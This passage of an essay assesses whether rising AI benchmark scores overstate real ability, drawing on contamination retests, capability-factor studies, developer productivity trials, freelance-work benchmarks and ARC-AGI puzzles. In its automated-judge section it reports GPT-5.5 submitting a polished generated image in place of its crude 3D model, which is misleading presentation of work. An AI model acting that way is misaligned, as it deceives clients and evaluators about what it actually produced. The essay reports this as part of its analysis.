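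None of these retests used questions from MMLU, where scores rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For inflation to explain half of that rise, GPT-4 would have to score about 21 points lower on an equally hard exam. A drop of 8 points, the largest in the GSM1k study, would explain about a fifth. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on MMLU without the listed options, which cut newer models' lead by about 6 points. This also suggests an effect well short of half, although their comparison concerns models released after GPT-4.

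### New contests and new mathematics

Mathematicians and programmers write new contest problems every year. A contest held after a model's training has ended works as a retest, though some years are harder than others.

In spring 2025, reasoning models were doing very well on AIME, an American contest that asks only for a final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of the best models on the new problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The models had serious trouble producing rigorous arguments. This shows that a high AIME score was weak evidence that a model could write proofs, and skeptics could reasonably take it as a warning about high contest scores. It doesn't show that the AIME scores were inflated, because the Olympiad is harder and tests a different skill.

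The weakness didn't last long. That summer, AI systems performed at gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also sets new problems that call for proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because the problems were new to everyone, although practice on similar ones surely helped.

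Open problems rule out memorization better than remade tests do, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models can solve hard problems and still fail simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, measures how often this happens. Its 544 questions are in groups of four, each with one new question and three close variants. In one question, the model sees a row of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

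The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers also counted a group of variants as passed only if the model answered every variant correctly on every attempt. On that measure the five averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some smaller models did far worse, and one passed only 18.6% of the groups.

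A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885), so the lower figure doesn't mean that the single-try scores were inflated. The researchers also included an original question only if at least one of five leading models failed it in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots.

Consistency still matters to anyone who wants to give a model a task without checking the result. A person who can count mugs once can usually do it again, so readers who see a 97% score may think the model is more dependable than it is. But the forecasts for MATH and MMLU were about ordinary scores, which don't require old or new models to succeed repeatedly. And 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* involved visual perception, which neither MATH nor MMLU measured.

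## Did the tests measure narrower skills than their names suggest?

Retests and leak checks show whether a model can really answer the kind of question a benchmark contains, but not whether those questions represent the ability in the benchmark's name. Even if a model did equally well on a perfect retest, its score could still be weak evidence of "language understanding" or "reasoning".

### What a bar exam shows about a model

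A bar exam is meant to show which law graduates are fit to practice law. Lawyers must also work out what a client has not mentioned, follow a case for months and notice when a document is missing, and the exam covers little of this. The gap matters less for human candidates, because someone who has learned enough law to pass can nearly always remember last week's meeting too. A model that passes may have learned the law from text without acquiring such skills.

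As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts, psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores. This factor also predicts job performance, so an employer can learn something from a test that covers only a small part of the job.

A model's score has the same meaning as a person's only if the test works the same way for both. *Position* (2025) discusses this condition, which researchers call measurement invariance. In symbols:

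P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A person and a model of equal ability should have the same chance of any given score. Suppose 60% of people with a certain level of legal ability pass the exam, but 90% of models at that level pass because they remember statutes better. A pass is then weaker evidence of legal ability for a model than for a person. Researchers can look for such differences by fitting the same statistical model to both groups' answers and comparing the results. According to *Position*, nobody should treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's without checking this.

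### The case against general tests

Raji and colleagues compare general-purpose benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book, which is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that these benchmarks, like the museum, are finite and divided into arbitrary categories.

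The language benchmark GLUE is one example. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Half of the eight main tasks were forms of inference, and none tested how context changes what a speaker means. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft said its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, was an important milestone toward general AI.

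ImageNet, the photograph test, was far larger but also lopsided, with about 45% of its images from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more images or tasks would help. They recommend narrow tests with a clear purpose, along with other methods such as studying a system's errors.

A finite set of tasks can represent a broad ability if it is a random sample, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions. Pollsters know who the voters are, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up "language understanding" to sample from. This is a good reason not to treat a GLUE score as a measure of general ability, but it doesn't show that models lack that ability or that a model with a high GLUE score will do badly on other tests.

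Newer benchmarks have similar problems. Bean and colleagues selected 445 benchmarks for review from 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their team of 29 experts found at least one weakness in almost every paper they reviewed.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Chose questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
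| Compared results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities that researchers define in conflicting ways or can't define clearly. But when two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the review's percentages count obscure and famous benchmarks equally.

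The names of MATH and MMLU also suggest broader skills than contest problems and multiple-choice exams can measure, and those names may have led forecasters to expect slower progress.

### Scores that rise together

If every benchmark measured a separate narrow skill, gains on one would not go with gains on others, but they do.

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

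In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmark categories such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" measure different abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Scores on reasoning tests agreed with scores on knowledge tests about as well as with scores on other reasoning tests. The researchers also hid a fifth of the models' individual answers and predicted whether each was correct. Their predictions were barely more accurate when they gave each model separate ability scores for reasoning and knowledge than when they used a single score for both.

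The labels on these tests were misleading because the tests seemed to measure much the same thing, not because each measured something narrower than its label. BBQ, for example, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on the reasoning tests than to rankings on the other bias tests.

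Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results, perhaps because words like "bias" cover several things. Among the capability tests, only the summarization results clearly differed from the rest.

### One ability number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to predict scores on many benchmarks from a single number for each model. Their formula is:

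score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. As ability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve, staying near 0% while the test is far too hard and leveling off near 100% when it is far too easy. The slope is steep when most questions are about equally difficult.

To fix the scale, the team gave WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has an ability of 2.65. The formula predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gain of 10 points. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, it predicts scores of 17% and 93%, a gain of 76 points for the same improvement in ability.

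Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the benchmark's average score. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts, because the program was fitted to the same scores. Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks.

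Predicting scores that the method hasn't seen is a harder check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their method looks for two underlying factors instead of one. When they hid half of a model's scores, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 newer models, using only five of each model's scores and data from before its release.

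Estimates of how much a single factor explains vary widely:

- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half of the variation in scores, across a broad set of tests that includes vision and computer use.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks.
- Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 78% to 90% in small groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores.
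- Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU.

Most of these figures are above the 40–60% typical for people, so models' abilities are correlated at least as strongly as people's on the tests that researchers commonly use. This doesn't resolve the bar exam problem, because those tests may not measure the skills that examiners take for granted.

A single ability number can't reveal every kind of score inflation. A model that had memorized one benchmark's leaked answers would score higher on that benchmark than its estimated ability predicts. But if developers overfitted their models to all the benchmarks at once, the estimated ability would rise along with the scores, so none of the scores would look unusual.

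### General ability or training for every test

Scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to general ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age, though neither causes the other. Similarly, the oldest language models do badly on almost every test and the newest do well. Even if coding and arithmetic had improved through separate work, with neither helping the other, their scores would still be closely correlated across models from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of model release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that developers optimize for well-known benchmarks.

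One remedy is to compare models of similar age, as Krakauer did with MATH, MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. The drop might mean that newer reasoning models are more specialized, but four models are too few to tell. Strong models had also come close to the maximum score on some of these tests, which left little variation to explain.

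Desai and colleagues, who had more data, repeated their analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. So general improvement over the years can't fully explain why reasoning and knowledge tests agree. Part of the agreement may come from the tests' format, however. In one comparison, having the same format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same ability.

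Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The contingent world fits the researcher François Chollet's argument that developers can give a model skill at a task by supplying enough training data. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

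Some evidence favors the contingent world. After removing the general factor, Burnham found a weaker pattern that separated Anthropic's Claude models from most others. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step tasks with tools, but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. These differences would be hard to explain if developers could improve only one general ability. But Burnham's pattern was only borderline statistically significant, and some specialization is compatible with a large shared ability.

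The early history of language models fits the deep world better. As Burnham points out, models trained simply to predict web text overtook specialized systems on many language tests. GPT-3, for example, scored well above chance on MMLU without special training for it. Minerva is a more mixed case, since it needed extra mathematical text but then improved on other tests as well as MATH.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) studied the effect of preparation by letting every model practice the type of task in a test before scoring it. Afterward, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, were much more similar. Uneven preparation seems to have hidden some of the ability that both tests measure, because giving every model practice should have weakened the agreement between the tests if different amounts of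 practice had created it. Both tests are about mathematics, though, so the result supports a shared mathematical skill and not necessarily a wider one.

Burnham suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. On Epoch AI's podcast, he also proposed keeping two unrelated tests hidden, one of routine office work and one of video games, and watching whether scores on both rise at the same time. Results from either method would be hard to interpret because developers keep their training data secret, and a task that looks unusual to outsiders may closely resemble one that a developer has bought for training.

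A more decisive experiment would train copies of the same model on one skill each, then test every copy on all the other skills. In the deep world, training on law would also improve unrelated skills such as planning a delivery route, while in the contingent world it would improve little besides law. The experiments with Minerva and Olmo 3 covered too few unrelated skills to tell the two apart.

Which of the two worlds we are in matters most for work that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, rising scores are a sign that models are also improving at that work. In the contingent world, models improve at it only if developers invest in the right training, and anyone who assumes that high test scores carry over automatically will overestimate the models.

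## Did high scores carry over to real work?

If weak tests explain the fast progress, models may improve on many tests at once without improving at the jobs those tests are supposed to represent. Researchers have checked this mainly in software development and freelance work.

### How a job differs from a test task

A SWE-bench Verified problem comes with a written description and a fixed set of tests. A developer at work may start from a customer's complaint that a monthly report "looks wrong". She has to find out which figure is wrong, whether the company wants it changed and which other programs depend on it. In a large system, she must also follow conventions that may be unwritten.

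Automatic tests also miss much of what makes code good. Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file. One developer adds a two-line check to the function that opens files. Another copies the 200-line function, adds the check to the copy and uses that instead. Both fixes pass a test that opens an empty file, but the second leaves two copies of the function that someone must keep consistent. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to include, would probably reject the second fix.

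A test task can also be harder than the real work it represents. OpenAI points out that people wrote open-source issues for collaborators, who often discussed them at length before settling on a fix. A model gets no such discussion, and it may also fail because some tests are overly strict, as OpenAI's audit found.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 problems. Five models, dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, wrote the patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

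The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score was 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others failed to fix the problem or broke code elsewhere in the program. Only these functional failures show that the tests passed code that didn't work, since the tests weren't designed to check style.

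The models had just one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and doesn't interpret the results as a limit on what the models can do.

Weak tests can explain fast progress only if the gap between the two scores grew. The table gives METR's estimates. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

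| Comparison | Average gap (points) | Growth per year (points) | Standard error of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that set records | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five, without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |

Only the last row shows clear growth, and some of it is automatic. If maintainers reject a third of all patches, including good ones, the gap widens as a model passes more tests. A model whose patches were as good as the human ones would show a gap of 13 points if it passed 40% of the tests and 26 points if it passed 80%.

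The first row allows a rough estimate of how much of the progress was inflated. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems, and the newest, about 15 months later, passed on 63, which is a gain of about 28 percentage points a year. If the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, about a third of that gain would disappear under the maintainers' stricter standard.

The reasons for rejection also changed. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches worked and were turned down only because they were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, and an automatic test would have missed much of that improvement.

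### Did AI make developers faster?

Code that a maintainer would accept saves no time if getting it from an AI takes longer than writing it by hand. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI saved time in a randomized trial for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

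The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had expected it to make them faster. The result also surprised METR, because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, and a developer spends r minutes instructing a model and checking its work. The model succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the developer does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then

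time = r + (1 − p)h

which is less than h only if r is less than p × h. For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, AI saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 30 minutes. If maintainers would reject half of the apparent successes, the limit falls to 15 minutes. A model can therefore improve for years on a benchmark before it saves an expert any time.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the 47 new developers 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Either result could be due to chance.

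These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, but concluded in a February progress report that recent models do speed developers up materially (METR, 2026).

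Even a reliable measure of speed could overstate how much AI helps, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise skip. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, surveyed between February and April, how much more value they created with AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand. The time saved is large, but the dashboard may be worth little more than an hour of the researcher's work.

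Because some people refuse to work without AI, a newer study design gives it to everyone. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published in November 2026, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The newer model was clearly more useful for this task, but the task was tidy and its result was easy to measure.

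### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work.

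Three human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

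In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Nearly half of the deliverables were poor, and more than a third were incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did better at editing audio, designing logos and writing reports.

As with the bar exam, poor results on real work don't show that the high test scores were false. An AI system can be good at mathematics and still be unable to check whether a 3D model looks right.

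The record then rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and, by mid-2026, to 15.8% with Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is about 99 projects, up from 6 projects thirteen months earlier.

Part of the rise probably came from a better harness. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an original spending limit of $30 per project. By mid-2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. These changes make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved, but clients benefit from usable work either way.

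### When software replaces the judges

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until the overall pass rate it gave four older models was close to the human judges' rate, then used it to judge two newer models.

| Models | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
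| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Success rose by almost 16 points from the older models to Opus 4.8 according to the automated judge, but by only 5 according to people, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain was inflation. This is a clear example of the growing inflation that the weak-tests explanation requires. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

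The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but it badly misjudged how much better some were than others. The Remote Labor Index's main scores come from people, so they don't include this error.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a patch, without having them review each one. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the coding company had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Graders check whether the model's code works, includes good tests, avoids unnecessary changes and follows the project's style.

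Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark in which an agent works alone on a single issue, and its patch must pass hidden tests and meet a list of criteria written by a maintainer. The list can catch problems that ordinary tests would miss, such as a duplicated 200-line function. But it is only a way to predict whether a maintainer would accept the patch, and it may miss faults that its author didn't anticipate.

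Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. Thirteen days later, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest among the models it compared. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was at least 97%. FrontierCode's tasks are both harder and more strictly graded, so the gap doesn't measure how inflated SWE-bench Verified scores were.

### A lag or an illusion

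At any one date, models' success rate on real work was far below their benchmark scores. The gap could mean that the progress was an illusion, with scores rising because models got better at passing tests. If so, success at real work should stay low. It could also mean that models were gaining useful skills but needed more of them, or needed them to be more reliable, before anyone could use the results. In that case, success at real work should rise later.

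Reliability alone can cause a long lag. Suppose a project has n parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and the client rejects the work if any part is wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

P = pⁿ

If a project has 20 parts and all of them must be right, a model that gets 83% of parts right completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets 96% right completes about 44%. A benchmark that scored each part separately would show only a 13-point rise from one high score to another.

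The parts in this example don't have to correspond to hours of work. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly, yet it might finish in minutes a coding task that takes a person hours.

The index offers some direct evidence that models were improving at the work before many of their projects became good enough to accept. In October 2025, nearly all the deliverables failed, but when judges compared pairs of them and chose the better one, newer models generally ranked higher than older ones. The success rate rose steeply over the following year.

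Fable 5.2 completed about 16 times as many projects as Manus, but by the same arithmetic, it need not be 16 times as skilled. The index began in late 2025, so it can't show whether the models behind the forecasting misses of 2022 and 2023 were already improving at this kind of work.

The lag may last longer where success is hard to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever its code passes a test, but they have no comparable test for a promising research idea. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that require judgment in METR's November update. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the staff rated recent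 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in tasks that its own researchers gave to AI agents. The agents did worse on these than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

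### Can developers train for these measures too?

The Remote Labor Index and FrontierCode are also benchmarks, so developers can prepare their models for them. Memorizing the Remote Labor Index would be difficult because 230 of its 240 projects are private and none of the descriptions can be found by searching the web. But a developer could buy thousands of similar freelance projects and train a model on them. If the model could then design a logo that a new client would accept, it could really do that job, but it might not be able to do jobs it hadn't trained for.

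In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores on the index rise, but warn that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or managing a team, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that a model could replace a freelancer, because freelancers may spend much of a project finding out what the client wants.

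It is harder to prepare an AI model for ordinary work than for a benchmark, because nobody chose the tasks as a test. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI's developers and outside contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates.

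The estimates could be wrong in the same way as the automated judge's, and more code isn't always more useful. People also chose the tasks and directed the work, so the output on those days doesn't show what an agent could do alone. But the project accepted all of these changes into a product that people use, whereas half of the test-passing patches in METR's study would have been rejected.

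## What happened to tests designed to resist shortcuts?

If shortcuts accounted for most of the gains on ordinary benchmarks, scores should rise slowly on tests that block shortcuts. Researchers have been building such tests since 2011, and models have mostly beaten the newer ones faster than the older ones.

### Sentences that turn on one word

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. One item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the question is what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The other words stay the same, so a model can't learn to associate any of them with one answer. Niven and Kao later used the same idea when they mirrored the items of the argument test.

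In a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program answered 58% of the opening-round questions correctly. By 2019, about eight years after the challenge was introduced, a version of the language model RoBERTa had scored 90% on the standard set, close to human scores. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", a later history co-written by two of the challenge's creators, accepted the result but doubted that the winning systems had common sense.

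Some items did contain clues. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a model can choose the lions because texts often mention lions and predators together. WinoGrande, a much larger set from 2019, tried to remove such items. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and RoBERTa turned each one into a list of numbers. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and discarded the items that the classifiers usually got right, which left about 12,000.

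People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model at first scored 79%. A Google model trained on WinoGrande's practice items reached 96% in early 2022, so the filtered test lasted about a third as long as the original. The filter removed only patterns that simple classifiers could find, and a stronger model may have used other patterns. But GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing five examples, which gave it little chance to learn the crowdworkers' habits.

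### Questions written to fool a model

For ANLI, another test from 2019, crowdworkers were each given a premise and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a leading model would get wrong. Other people checked the label. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new items and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. GPT-3 scored about 40% on the third round in 2020, when guessing would score 33%. By early 2022 the record was about 75%, so ANLI had not saturated, but scores were rising quickly.

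Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, let such attacks continue indefinitely. Visitors tried to fool current models at several tasks, including inference and detecting hate speech. Because visitors keep adding questions, Dynabench can't saturate like an ordinary benchmark. Its results measure how often people can still fool a particular model.

Models first score low on these tests partly because the designers remove questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose people write 1,000 questions, a model answers 900 correctly, and the designers keep the 100 it missed. That model scores 0% on the finished test, although it answered 90% of the original questions. An equally good model that makes different mistakes will score higher, and the difference will look like progress.

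### Measuring how fast a system learns

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by adding training data or by writing it into the program. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system knows at the start and how much practice it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million. They would score the same on a test of playing strength, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

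To measure this, he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Solvers need no prior knowledge beyond what young children have, such as the fact that objects hold together and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

Suppose a puzzle's rule is to fill closed shapes with magenta, and the solver must work this out from three examples. The first shows a green square outline on a black background, then the same square filled in. The second has two green outlines, one with a gap in its side, and only the closed one is filled. In the third, a closed outline that isn't square is filled too. The solver then sees a new grid with five outlines and must produce the finished picture. Someone who decided after the first example that the rule was about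 squares would get it wrong.

A language model receives the grids as rows of numbers, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Changing the black center of a green square to magenta turns the rows 333, 303, 333 into 333, 363, 333. Every cell must be right, and the solver gets only two attempts, so guessing almost never works.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, publishes some puzzles so that people can learn the format, but counts only scores on hidden ones. ARC-AGI-2, the second version, has 120 "semi-private" puzzles for testing commercial models. These puzzles could leak because testing sends them to the companies' servers. The foundation keeps another 120 fully private and uses them for contests whose entries run offline.

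### Four slow years, then a jump

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Programs built for the puzzles did better. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version of the test, the winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% by further training a model on each puzzle's examples.

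During the slow years, the record on MATH rose from 6.9% to 69.6%, while language models gained almost nothing on ARC-AGI-1, where memory couldn't help. This suggests that models improved at mathematics without improving much at learning new rules from a few examples, so MATH scores alone would have overstated their progress in general reasoning. The weak-tests explanation also predicts this pattern, but ARC-AGI-1 differs from MATH in more than its resistance to shortcuts. The altered MATH problems are much closer to a version of MATH with the shortcuts removed, and the strongest models did well on them.

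In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed, so the format was not new to o3.

The puzzles also did not require broad ability. Chollet and colleagues describe a small network, with 7 million parameters, that was trained only on such puzzles and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs, had scored 5%.

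ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. That November, the contest winner scored 24%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Adding outside software that made it check and revise its answers raised its score to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By March 2026, both versions were "effectively saturated", according to The Decoder.

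The latest contest suggests that leaked puzzles weren't essential to this rise. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on the fully private puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had to submit a system that ran offline, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the test puzzles were hidden.

### Overfitting to the format

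In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that a model can overfit even to puzzles it has never seen. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble one from training. Because a reasoning model can handle puzzles somewhat different from those it trained on, it will have little left to learn during the test.

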